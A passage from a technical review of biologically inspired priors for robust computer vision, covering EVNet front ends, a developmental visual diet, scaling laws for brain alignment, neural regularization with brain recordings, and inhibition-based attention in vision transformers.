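| Domain shift | 38.1 − 33.3 = 4.8 | 44.2 − 42.8 = 1.4 |
| Attacked | 28.3 − 8.3 = 20.0 | 30.7 − 14.3 = 16.4 |
| Clean | 70.4 − 75.4 = −5.0 | 72.0 − 76.0 = −4.0 |

Each subtraction is the EVNet's accuracy minus the plain ResNet-50's. PRIME removed nearly four fifths of the front end's gain on corrupted images and about 70% of its gain under domain shift, but less than a fifth of its gain under attack. The remaining 0.6-point gain on corrupted images is probably not due to chance, since repeated runs differed by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. But it comes with a 4.0-point loss in accuracy on clean images.

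PRIME alone raised the plain network's accuracy by 13.5 points on corrupted images, almost five times as much as the front end did, and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. Some of this improvement may come from the longer training, but the longer training doesn't affect the gains in the right-hand column, because both networks had it.

Piper and colleagues conclude that biological architecture and augmentation bring complementary benefits. They base this on a Robustness Score, which averages accuracy on corrupted images, under domain shift and under attack. Adding the biological front end raised the score by 6.2 points even when the model was already trained with PRIME augmentation. Almost 90% of that gain came from accuracy under attack, which the front end improves a lot and PRIME improves little. The two methods' benefits mostly overlap on natural distortions.

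The combined gain is also smaller than the sum of the separate gains. If the gains added up, the EVNet with PRIME would score 39.1 + 2.8 + 13.5 = 55.4% on corrupted images, but it scored 53.2%. Under attack, it would score 34.3%, but it scored 30.7%.

The attack figures are averages over 12 attacks, from very weak to very strong. Without PRIME, the EVNet's accuracy was 62.7% when the attacker could change each pixel value by a quarter of a step, 38.8% at one step and 3.0% at four steps, the usual limit for ImageNet. The plain network scored 23.4%, 0.4% and 0.2%. Piper and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws of the noise, ran 64 attack iterations, and found that increasing either number made little difference. The gain against small changes therefore looks real, but the network still gets almost every image wrong at the usual limit.

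The comparison with the VOneNet is even less favourable to the new block. With PRIME, the VOneNet scored 53.4% on corrupted images and 44.3% under domain shift, a fraction of a point better than the EVNet on both. The EVNet was 2.0 points better under attack and 2.0 points worse on clean images. With augmentation this strong, adding a model of the retina and thalamus to a model of V1 did not improve accuracy on natural distortions.

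### Removing one part at a time

Piper and colleagues also trained EVNets without PRIME, removing one part from each. The table shows the change from the full EVNet in percentage points. The attack column covers only the six weaker attacks, so it isn't comparable with the averages above.

| Part removed | Attacked | Corrupted | Domain shift | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P cells | −7.1 | −7.0 | −4.5 | −9.8 |
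| M cells | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Light adaptation | +1.3 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Contrast normalization | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Noise in the SubcorticalBlock | −5.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +2.1 |
| VOneBlock | −2.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Removing the VOneBlock lowered the network's accuracy under attack by 2.0 points and slightly raised it on everything else. Four channels of simple spot filters with noise can therefore do most of what 512 channels of V1 filters did in the earlier networks. In the 2024 precursor, the benefits of the two stages had seemed to add up. With ResNet-18, the retina model alone improved accuracy on corruptions by 12.7% in relative terms, the V1 model alone by 10.3%, and both together by 18.1%. On full-size ImageNet images, however, the subcortical stage alone did better on corruptions than both stages together.

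The effect of the noise depends on where it enters the network. Piper and colleagues removed the noise from the SubcorticalBlock and increased it in the VOneBlock to keep the total the same, but the network still lost 5.3 points under attack.

Two other parts, the M cells and contrast normalization, made the front end more like a real V1 without making it more robust. The score for how closely the front end's responses resemble those of V1 neurons fell from 0.826 to 0.763 without the M cells, and to 0.768 without contrast normalization. Removing either part changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on each of the four measures. Resemblance to V1 had not explained the robustness of the original VOneNets either.

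The front end also raised accuracy on corrupted images with two smaller networks, by 3.8 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 3.3 for CORnet-Z, but it lowered their accuracy on clean images by 6.7 and 8.5 points, respectively. Like ResNet-50, both are CNNs trained only on ImageNet. Piper and colleagues present their approach as a biologically grounded alternative to vision transformers, but they did not test a vision transformer, either for comparison or with the front end attached.

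### Growing up in 300 passes

The developmental visual diet changes only the training images, so it works with any architecture. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human visual sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25. They fitted smooth curves to these measurements and used the curves to degrade each training image to suit the network's simulated age.

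For sharpness, they blurred the image with a Gaussian filter. Its standard deviation in pixels is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × width / (100 × acuity)

Acuity is the fraction opticians use, so 20/20 is 1. A person with 20/600 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 600 feet. In an image 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision corresponds to a blur of about 9 pixels, compared with 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

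For contrast, they used a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into stripe patterns of different widths and orientations. They deleted every pattern with less power than the threshold

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the simulated age in months. β and λ control how high the threshold is at birth and how fast it falls. With β at 0.0001, the threshold at birth removes every pattern with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power, which erases faint texture and leaves the broad outlines. By adulthood C is 1, so the threshold is zero.

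For colour, they mixed a grey copy of the image with the original and increased the share of the original as colour vision matured.

A third setting, α, is the number of months that pass in each epoch, or pass through the training data. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of the three settings on a small dataset and found that stronger degradation raised shape bias but lowered accuracy. They kept three versions:

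- DVD-S, for shape, ages one month per epoch, so 25 years take 300 epochs.
- DVD-B, for balance, ages two months per epoch, so 25 years take 150.
- DVD-P, for performance, ages four months per epoch, so 25 years take 75.

Lu and colleagues trained all networks for 300 epochs, first on mini-ecoset (280,000 pictures in 112 categories), then with the same settings on ecoset (1.5 million pictures in 565 categories) and on ImageNet. On ecoset, the plain ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. DVD-P raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. DVD-B raised shape bias to 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S reached a shape bias of 0.90, compared with about 0.96 for adults.

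These scores are medians over 16 categories, so they aren't directly comparable with the EVNet's 48.9%. They may also be slightly too high because Lu and colleagues chose the three versions partly by their shape bias, although the settings still worked on two larger datasets.

DVD-B increased shape bias in all nine architectures tested, including two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16. This evidence is broader than the evidence for EVNets, but it concerns shape bias, not accuracy on damaged images. The transformers were also trained on datasets of ordinary size, so the result doesn't show how the diet would affect a model pretrained on web-scale data.

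### Better than GPT-4o at what?

Lu and colleagues compared their networks with much larger models, and the diet produced the highest shape bias. They also tested the models on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which a scene, such as a forest or a medieval village, forms the outline of an object. The table shows how often each model named the object.

| Model | Hidden object named |
|---|---|
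| ResNet-50 | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained on pictures in artistic styles | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 15.5% |
| DVD-P | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| DVD-S | 36.2% |

DVD-S's result is impressive for a small network trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but the comparison with the chatbots is less clear than it looks. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted the chatbots to find the shape, but the prompt in their methods section doesn't mention a hidden shape. It instructs the model to act as an ImageNet classifier and pick one of 1,000 labels. If the picture shows a village that forms the outline of a cat, naming a building is a fair answer to that prompt. The chatbots may therefore have scored low because they tend to name the scene, not because they can't find the shape. The three chatbots also date from 2024 and early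 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Neither test shows that the diet makes a network more accurate than a large model on foggy, noisy or attacked photographs. On such images, Lu and colleagues tested networks trained with the diet only against ResNet-50s trained on the same data, some of them adversarially.

### Damaged pictures and very weak attacks

In that narrower comparison, Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of image damage, each at five levels of severity. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the plain network under noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate on pictures with quality problems such as heavy JPEG compression. As objects and faces became more blurred, its accuracy fell about as gradually as people's did.

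These are ratios, so the gains in percentage points may be smaller than they sound. Still, the baseline was better than in many earlier studies, because both networks also trained with ordinary augmentation, including random blur, grey-scale copies and changes in brightness. The gain under rain and snow is the most interesting, since the diet contains nothing like them and EVNets did worse on weather. But Lu and colleagues used their own set of corruptions, which left out fog, instead of ImageNet-C, so the two methods may differ less than they seem to.

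The attacks were again very weak, with a maximum budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step in pixel value. At that budget, accuracy rose from 17% to 40% under a one-step attack and from 11% to 39% under PGD. Lu and colleagues also count random noise as a "black-box attack", though it is a common corruption.

This matters for the claim that the diet is a competitive alternative to adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks did well against the computed attacks, but DVD-B did better against random noise, with about twice their accuracy under the strongest impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. It also took less than a quarter of the computing time. The diet may well be the better choice for damaged pictures, but the experiments don't show that it can replace adversarial training against a serious attacker.

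### A biological prior or a well-chosen augmentation?

The diet's schedule comes from measurements of human eyesight, but the diet, like PRIME, works by altering training images. The difference between them must be in the order of the images or the choice of alterations.

To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues trained DVD-B with the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order instead of by age. In three runs of each version, the network with the natural order had a clearly higher shape bias than the shuffled one from a simulated age of about 20 months onward. This is good evidence that the order of the degraded images affects shape bias. But the published comparison covers choices between shape and texture, not accuracy on damaged images, so the order may or may not explain the gains in robustness.

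The choice of alterations owes less to the details of biology. Lu and colleagues trained networks with only some of the three abilities developing, one run for each combination:

| What develops | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain network) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast also contributed most to robustness, while sharpness and colour helped mainly with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression. But the contrast step is the least realistic of the three. It applies a hard threshold to the power of each pattern, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is only a rough stand-in for human contrast sensitivity. Shape bias hardly changed when they used more realistic versions. A long period of training without faint detail seems to be necessary, but the exact shape of the human sensitivity curve may not matter.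 Training with an arbitrary schedule that removed the same amount of detail would test this.

A shape preference can also develop without degraded images. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained transformers on the views of an agent moving through the world. The models relied on colour at first and later on shape, and controlled experiments traced the change to seeing many views of the same object.

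Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They trained ResNets and vision transformers without labels on videos of objects and on recordings from a camera on an infant's head. Over the first 30% of training, the images went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. Throughout training, the loss also rewarded similar responses to neighbouring video frames. The networks recognized objects better than networks with standard training, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. Cai and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

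Their results support the general idea of starting with poor vision but do not replicate the diet. Their schedule leaves out contrast, which mattered most in Lu and colleagues' work, and adds the link between video frames, which could explain some of the gain. No direct replication seems to have appeared yet. The diet has since been published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the Lifeboat Foundation.

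The most useful missing experiment is a comparison with PRIME. The diet and PRIME both alter training images, so their benefits could overlap even more than those of PRIME and the EVNet front end.

### Does more shape bias mean more accuracy?

People rely on shape and cope well with damaged pictures, and the two traits also go together in models trained on the developmental diet. DVD-S had the highest shape bias and, on most tests, the highest accuracy on damaged images, followed by DVD-B and then DVD-P. But the same training produced both traits, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. The order was different on clean images, where DVD-B was less accurate than DVD-P.

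The EVNet experiments show that shape bias can rise while robustness falls. Without its P cells, the network's shape bias rose from 48.9% to 77.8%, while its accuracy on corrupted images fell from 41.9% to 34.9%. Without light adaptation, shape bias rose to 70.0% and accuracy on corrupted images fell by 1.5 points. A network that has lost its colour channels and fine detail has less texture information to use, so it follows shape more often when the two conflict, even if it hasn't necessarily become better at recognizing shapes.

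A high score on the standard shape test doesn't guarantee a good score on a different one. The ResNet-50 trained on pictures in artistic styles was among the most shape-biased models in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, but it named only 14.3% of the hidden objects in IllusionBench. DVD-P, with a shape bias about twice that of a plain network, scored only two percentage points higher.

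## 2024 to 2026: how the value of a built-in prior changes as training data grows

The networks with biological priors described so far were trained on at most about 1.5 million images. Whether their gains would survive training on a thousand times as many depends on what the prior supplies. If the network could also learn it from enough examples, the prior saves data, but its advantage fades as the training set grows. The advantage lasts if the prior supplies something the network could not learn from ordinary images, however many it saw.

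### Saving data or raising the ceiling

Many measures of a network's performance follow a simple curve as training data grows:

S = E − A × X^(−a)

S is the score and X is the number of training images. E is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches. The parameter A sets how far below the ceiling the network is at a given X, and the parameter a sets how quickly more data narrows that gap.

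A data-saving prior makes A smaller, and a ceiling-raising prior makes E larger. The table compares the two using invented numbers, with a = 0.3 throughout.

| Training images | Plain network (E = 0.55, A = 2) | Data-saving prior (E = 0.55, A = 1) | Ceiling-raising prior (E = 0.58, A = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.424 | 0.487 | 0.454 |
| 1 million | 0.518 | 0.534 | 0.548 |
| 100 million | 0.542 | 0.546 | 0.572 |

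The data-saving prior leads the plain network by 0.063 with 10,000 training images but by only 0.004 with 100 million. The ceiling-raising prior leads by 0.03 at every dataset size. A researcher who compared the two priors using 10,000 training images would pick the data-saving prior, which is the wrong choice for a large model.

A data-saving prior keeps working at scale. In this example, halving A always has the same effect as using about ten times as many images, because 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10. This matters a great deal to someone who has 10,000 images and can't get more, but hardly at all to a company with billions.

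A prior that rules out something useful can reduce the data a network needs but also lower the best performance it can reach. With A = 1 and E = 0.53, the network with the prior would outperform the plain one up to about 460,000 images and do worse after that. An experiment at a single data size can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to train networks with and without the prior at several data sizes and measure how the gap changes.

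### More than 600 networks compared with monkey brains

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks on ImageNet, ecoset and subsets with as few as one image per category. They measured how closely the networks resembled the brain, not how robust they were. The networks included ResNets, vision transformers, ConvNeXts (a newer type of CNN) and CORnet-S, a recurrent network that passes signals through some of its layers more than once.

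*Brain alignment* measures how well weighted sums of a network's internal responses predict the activity recorded in V1, V2, V4 and IT of monkeys that saw the same pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity on pictures left out of the fitting, relative to the highest possible score. *Behavioural alignment* measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do.

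They fitted these curves to the results:

- brain alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)
- behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the number of computing operations used in training, in units of 10^13, and it grows with both network size and the amount of data. According to the curves, increasing training from 10^19 to 10^20 operations raises behavioural alignment from 0.39 to 0.47, but brain alignment only from 0.42 to 0.44.

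If the curve for brain alignment holds, more computing will not raise alignment above 0.48. The curve for behavioural alignment approaches 1, but so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take about 10^32 operations. Perfect behavioural alignment is therefore not a realistic forecast. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

Built-in structure helped most when models had little or no training data. ResNets predicted brain responses fairly well even with random weights, while transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed more data before they improved. CORnet-S scored higher than the other CNNs and the transformers when data was scarce, but the scores converged as the training sets grew, as one would expect if the prior reduces the need for data.

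Extra compute improved alignment with behaviour and IT the most, and alignment with V1 the least. A V1 front end may therefore still help make a large model more brain-like. This is a weaker argument for expecting it to improve robustness, since experiments with VOneNets and EVNets showed that resembling V1 more closely doesn't reliably make a network more robust.

The number of images is only a rough measure of training data. Gokce and Schrimpf trained one network on 1.2 million handwritten digits, about as many images as ImageNet has, and its brain alignment barely improved. Photographs of scenes also helped less than the same number of photographs of objects.

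### Eight sets of brain recordings

The follow-up study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), tested whether the ceiling was specific to a few monkey recordings. Of its eight datasets, three came from electrodes in macaques and five from people, recorded with EEG, MEG (which measures the brain's magnetic fields) or fMRI (which measures changes in blood oxygen).

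The curve has one extra term:

S = E − A × (X + 10^λ)^(−α)

The term 10^λ accounts for how slowly transformers improve on small datasets. While X is much smaller than 10^λ, adding images hardly changes the score.

Gokce and colleagues fitted the curves to the roughly 600 earlier networks, which had trained on at most 1.4 million images. They then tested the curves on 12 other models, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, some of which had trained on about two billion images. These models followed the predicted curves, and brain alignment levelled off on all eight datasets. This check makes the ceiling much more credible than the earlier networks alone could, though it applies to current training methods and may not hold for others.

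CORnet-S again scored well after very little training, while transformers scored lower. With more data, the gap narrowed, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. If CORnet-S's built-in structure only reduced the amount of data it needed, transformers should catch up but not overtake it, so the structure may also slightly lower the best score it can reach.

Differences in size or training method could explain some of the transformers' late lead. CORnet-S came in one size, with 53 million weights, while the transformers had up to 304 million. The transformers and ConvNeXts also followed their designers' training recipes, whereas the other networks had only random cropping and flipping as augmentation.

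### Can brain recordings lift the ceiling?

More photographs stopped improving brain alignment, so Gokce and colleagues tried adding brain data to networks already trained on ImageNet. Their method is a form of neural regularization:

1. Fit a set of weights, called a readout, that predicts the brain recordings from the network's internal responses.
2. Freeze the readout.
3. Adjust the network itself so that the predictions improve, alternating between brain data and labelled ImageNet pictures so that it keeps its ability to classify.

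Training ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on brain data raised its average brain alignment only slightly, from 0.529 to 0.535, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. The larger ViT-L reached an alignment of 0.539 without brain data. In a separate comparison on six of the datasets, changing only the readout, the method used to measure alignment, raised the average from 0.516 to 0.527, about twice the gain from training on brain data.

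The gain is small but doesn't appear to be due to chance. It grew with the number of recordings and showed no sign of levelling off, except with one noisy EEG dataset. It also carried over to datasets recorded with a different method, where alignment rose by 0.005, compared with 0.011 on the dataset used for fine-tuning. When Gokce and colleagues shuffled the recordings, alignment fell, even on datasets not used for fine-tuning. In some of the earlier studies with small CNNs, shuffled recordings had worked almost as well as real ones, but those studies measured accuracy rather than alignment.

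The transformer, ViT-S, improved more than ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S on nearly every dataset, and these two CNNs often didn't improve or got slightly worse. Gokce and colleagues suggest that a transformer's features adapt more easily because the architecture constrains them less. If so, the early studies of neural regularization, which used only CNNs, may have tested the networks that benefit least from it. Recordings from later visual areas also helped more than those from early ones.

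The benefit didn't shrink steadily with model size either. It was 0.006 for ViT-S, 0.004 for ViT-B and 0.007 for ViT-L. This is the best evidence so far that a biological prior can raise the limit on a model's score, because the prior improved a score that more photographs were barely raising. But the networks had trained only on ImageNet, so CLIP or DINOv2 might gain less.

Training more aggressively on the brain recordings doesn't produce a larger gain. With five times as many passes through them and a learning rate 50 times as high, alignment fell by 0.058. A method that uses less compute, training a small set of added weights and leaving most of the network unchanged, kept about 70% of the original gain.

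### Does robust accuracy follow the same curves?

Both scaling studies measured resemblance to the brain, not accuracy on corrupted images, under domain shift or under attack, so applying their curves to robust accuracy is an inference. Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that adversarial training improved alignment with the brain gives it some support. But alignment can also change without a matching change in robustness, as it did when the VOneNet team removed the noise from VOneResNet50.

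The comparison of a ResNet and a vision transformer by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest thing to a direct test on corrupted images. The table shows the ResNet's accuracy minus the transformer's, in percentage points.

| Pretraining images | Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | +4.1 | +6.6 |
| 12.8 million | −6.9 | −4.7 |
| 300 million | −6.9 | −2.7 |

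As training data grew, the ResNet's lead turned into a deficit, and on corruptions the deficit was as large with 300 million images as with 12.8 million. If convolution only reduced the amount of data needed, the lead would have shrunk towards zero. The results look more like those of a prior that reduces the data needed but also limits how robust the network can become. On renditions the deficit was shrinking, so the two networks may end up close together. Three data sizes and one pair of networks are too little evidence to decide between these explanations, and convolution is a much broader assumption than a V1 front end.

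The V1 front end itself has results at only two training-set sizes. Without noise, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 1.7 points in networks trained on Tiny ImageNet and 2.7 points in networks trained on the full ImageNet. The gain did not shrink with the larger dataset, but the networks and image sizes also differed, and both datasets are far smaller than web-scale ones.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered a far wider range, with 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered pictures in six ways: changes of colour and contrast, two kinds of geometric overlay, edits to objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and the ImageNet-R renditions. They call all of these attacks, but none is an adversarial attack in the sense used here, because none is computed from the model's gradients.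 Their measure is the failure rate, the share of correctly labelled pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six, it followed

failure rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(training images)

in percentage points. By this formula, going from 1.3 million images to 2 billion lowers the failure rate by about 10 points.

Most of that improvement may come from model size, since models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both influences together, the effect of ten times as much data fell from 3.16 points to 0.46, while ten times as many weights lowered the failure rate by 12.5 points. By that estimate, the same step from 1.3 million to 2 billion images accounts for only about 1.5 points.

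This is the opposite of the result for brain alignment, where more data helped more than larger models, and it is another reason not to infer robustness from the alignment curves. But the effects of data and model size can only be roughly separated, because the 36 models also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close.

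None of the 36 models had a V1 front end or a neural loss. The formula also has no performance ceiling, so it can't show whether a prior reduces the data a model needs or raises the best performance it can reach. Finding out would require plotting accuracy on corrupted images against the amount of training data for the same network with and without a biological prior, which no published study seems to have done.

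### What brain recordings cost

A prior that saves data is worth having only if it costs less than the data it saves. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of recording people's brain activity while they look at pictures. The estimate uses publicly available prices, which vary a lot between countries and institutions.

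| Method | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| EEG | $263 |
| MEG | $550 |
| fMRI, standard (3 tesla) | $935 |
| fMRI, high-field (7 tesla) | $1,093 |

The Natural Scenes Dataset, one of the eight that Gokce and colleagues used, contains high-field fMRI recordings. Banville and colleagues estimate that scanning four of its participants, who saw 37,000 different pictures between them, cost $131,200, or about $3.50 per picture. This estimate is probably too low, because it covers about 120 hours of scanning and the recordings took 160. The EEG dataset that Guo and colleagues used for neural regularization was much cheaper, at an estimated $9,700 for 16,740 pictures, or about 58 cents each.

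At these prices, recording responses to all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs would cost about $750,000 with EEG and $4.6 million with high-field fMRI. Recording responses to a billion web pictures would cost about $3.5 billion with fMRI. The pictures are already online, so a developer mainly has to download and filter them, although training on them takes a lot of computing. The estimates leave out electrode recordings from monkeys, which many neural regularization studies used.

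Recruiting more volunteers may not help much. Banville and colleagues trained models to identify which picture a person was looking at from their brain activity. The models kept improving with more recordings from the same person, but adding people made little difference. Decoding brain activity is a different task from making a classifier robust, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, a laboratory would need a few people willing to spend hundreds of hours in a scanner.

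These costs apply to neural losses but not to every biological prior. The VOneBlock and the developmental visual diet, for example, reuse published measurements, so they need no new recordings.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. On the curve, built-in knowledge lowers A, so it looks good in early experiments, but leaves E unchanged or makes it worse.

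Piper and colleagues, who developed the EVNets, acknowledge that their approach seems to go against this lesson. But they argue that scaling alone hasn't made networks more brain-like, that alignment with the visual cortex levels off as models grow, and that architectures with stronger biological priors often align better than transformers.

The first two points are well supported, since both scaling studies found a ceiling for brain alignment. The third holds mainly when training data is limited. Gokce and colleagues found that transformers catch up with CORnet-S and can pass it. Their comparison didn't include a VOneNet or an EVNet, so a fixed front end might still keep an advantage that recurrence loses. Gokce and Schrimpf suggest VOneNets as a way to improve alignment without much more computing, but they didn't test this.

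Piper and colleagues' reply also has a different goal in mind from Sutton, who was concerned with how well a system performs its task rather than how closely it resembles the brain. Both could be right, since an EVNet might be a better model of V1 than any transformer and still be the wrong choice for classifying photographs taken in fog.

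## 2022 to 2026: biological priors in transformers and pretrained models

None of the scaling studies added a biological prior to a large model and measured its robustness. The direct test is to compare the robustness of a vision transformer, preferably one pretrained on web images, with and without the prior. Researchers have tried parts of this since 2022, but most either trained a small transformer from scratch or measured something other than robustness.

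### Four ways into a transformer

A pretrained transformer is harder to modify than a small CNN trained from scratch, because its layers have adjusted to one another. ViT-B/16, for example, starts with a patch embedding, a layer that turns the 768 pixel values of each patch (16 × 16 × 3) into a new list of 768 numbers. Every later layer depends on lists of that kind. A designer can add a prior in four places, and each causes a different problem:

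- A fixed front end can replace the patch embedding. The VOneBlock, the model of V1 used in VOneNets, produces 8,192 values for the area of one patch, so a new layer with about 6.3 million weights has to reduce them to 768. Until that layer is trained, the pretrained layers receive meaningless input.
- A filter can process the image before it enters the network. All the weights still fit, but the filtered pictures may look unlike anything in the pretraining data.
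- A new attention rule can use the old weights, but it changes the result in every layer, and the changes build up.
- Fine-tuning on brain recordings or human judgements leaves the architecture alone. It can, however, move the weights away from the values that made the model robust.

Similar problems arise in small CNNs. Barbulescu and colleagues needed a trainable layer to connect the VOneBlock to ResNet-18. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* also had to halve the filter spacing and reduce the assumed field of view from 8 degrees to 2 for the small images in Tiny ImageNet. Both studies trained their networks from scratch, so the other layers could adjust. Starting again would be more expensive for a developer who wants to keep the benefits of web-scale pretraining.

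### Inhibition inside attention

Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, changed the attention rule. In ordinary attention, each patch gets a raw score for every other patch, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Even a patch with a strongly negative score keeps a little weight. The new rule also calculates the softmin, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores, and subtracts it:

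inhibited weight = max(softmax weight − α × softmin weight, ε)

Here ε is a tiny positive number, and α sets the strength of the inhibition. Training starts with α at 1 and adjusts it. A final step rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 again.

Suppose four patches have raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and α is 1. Softmax gives them weights of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and softmin gives the same weights in reverse order. After subtraction and rescaling, the first two patches have weights of 80% and 20%, and the other two have almost none.

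The rule is inspired by push-pull inhibition in V1, where inhibition suppresses some neurons' responses to patterns other than the one they prefer. The resemblance is loose, because push-pull inhibition sharpens a neuron's response to a local pattern, while attention compares patches across the whole image. The rule's values also don't come from physiological measurements.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained two small transformers, ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S, from scratch on ImageNet, with and without inhibition. They trained each version three times and used the same augmentation for both, so the comparison isolates the gain from adding inhibition.

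| Test | ViT-S/16 | With inhibition | DeiT-S | With inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.9% | 79.0% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 39.4% | 40.4% | 42.2% | 42.9% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 81.6% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 83.5% |

Waterbirds tests whether a model relies on the background, and its worst group is water birds pictured on land. The gains are small, but unlike most V1 front ends, inhibition did not reduce clean accuracy. It also gave the lowest relative corruption error for both architectures, which measures how much a model's error rises from clean to corrupted images. Since clean accuracy hardly changed, accuracy on corrupted images should also be slightly higher. The main text ranks the models but does not give the size of this gain.

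Van der Wal and colleagues found that inhibition raised the share of the strongest attention that fell on the object by more than 25 percentage points, but raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by one point. Attention maps that look more sensible to a person are therefore weak evidence that a model has become much more robust.

Van der Wal and colleagues tested only small models trained on ImageNet and left larger ones to future work. Their rule adds no weights, so it could technically be applied to a model like CLIP. But it would change the output of every layer, so it might be safer to start with α near 0 and raise it slowly than to start at 1.

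### Processing only some of the patches

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that imitates eye movements. People see fine detail only near the centre of gaze and move their eyes to the parts of a scene that matter. Each block of the model combines information from a patch and its surroundings at three scales, then either processes that patch or passes it on unchanged. An extra loss keeps the share of processed patches near a chosen budget.

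With a budget of 50%, the model reached 81.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 80.9% for DeiT-S, and needed about 35% fewer arithmetic operations. Akkaya and colleagues report average improvements of 27% under attack, 6% against misleading shortcuts and 3% on corruptions, without having trained the model on any of these.

The comparison used ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Some of the gain may come from the small convolutions that produce the three scales, rather than from choosing where to look, because convolution is itself a prior that helps transformers when data is scarce. The yes-or-no choice of patches has no useful gradient, which could weaken some attacks. The 3% gain on corruptions doesn't depend on the strength of an attack, but it is small.

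Other transformers with a biological component were built for efficiency. *FViT* (2024), for example, uses Gabor filters instead of self-attention. Training adjusts these filters, so they may not stay close to those of V1. The paper describes advantages in computational efficiency and scalability.

### A transformer that resembled V4

An earlier transformer came to resemble the brain without any biological component. In *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer*, Berrios and Deza (2022) started with CrossViT-18, which processes an image in two parallel streams with different patch sizes. They took weights pretrained on ImageNet and continued training on adversarially perturbed and rotated images. They entered the model in a competition run by Brain-Score, a platform that measures how closely models match primate brain recordings and behaviour.

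| Training | Average Brain-Score | V4 score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.442 | 0.478 | 83.1% |
| Rotations | 0.458 | 0.495 | 79.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.462 | 0.508 | 64.6% |
| Both | 0.488 | 0.514 | 73.5% |

The last version came second in the competition and had the highest V4 score of any model at the time. It also resisted many-step attacks better than the other three versions, but its clean accuracy was 9.5 points lower than the pretrained model's.

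Berrios and Deza trained for robustness and got a closer match to the brain, whereas most work on biological priors makes networks more brain-like to improve robustness. Their result helps explain why robust networks often resemble the visual cortex. But it gives no reason to expect that making a network more brain-like will make it more robust, since adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the resemblance.

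### Learning which picture is the odd one out

The broadest test on pretrained models uses a prior from human behaviour instead of physiology. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that vision models often group objects by appearance. In one model, lizards were close to plants and fruits of similar texture or colour, whereas people group lizards with other animals. The work appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025), which employs several of its authors.

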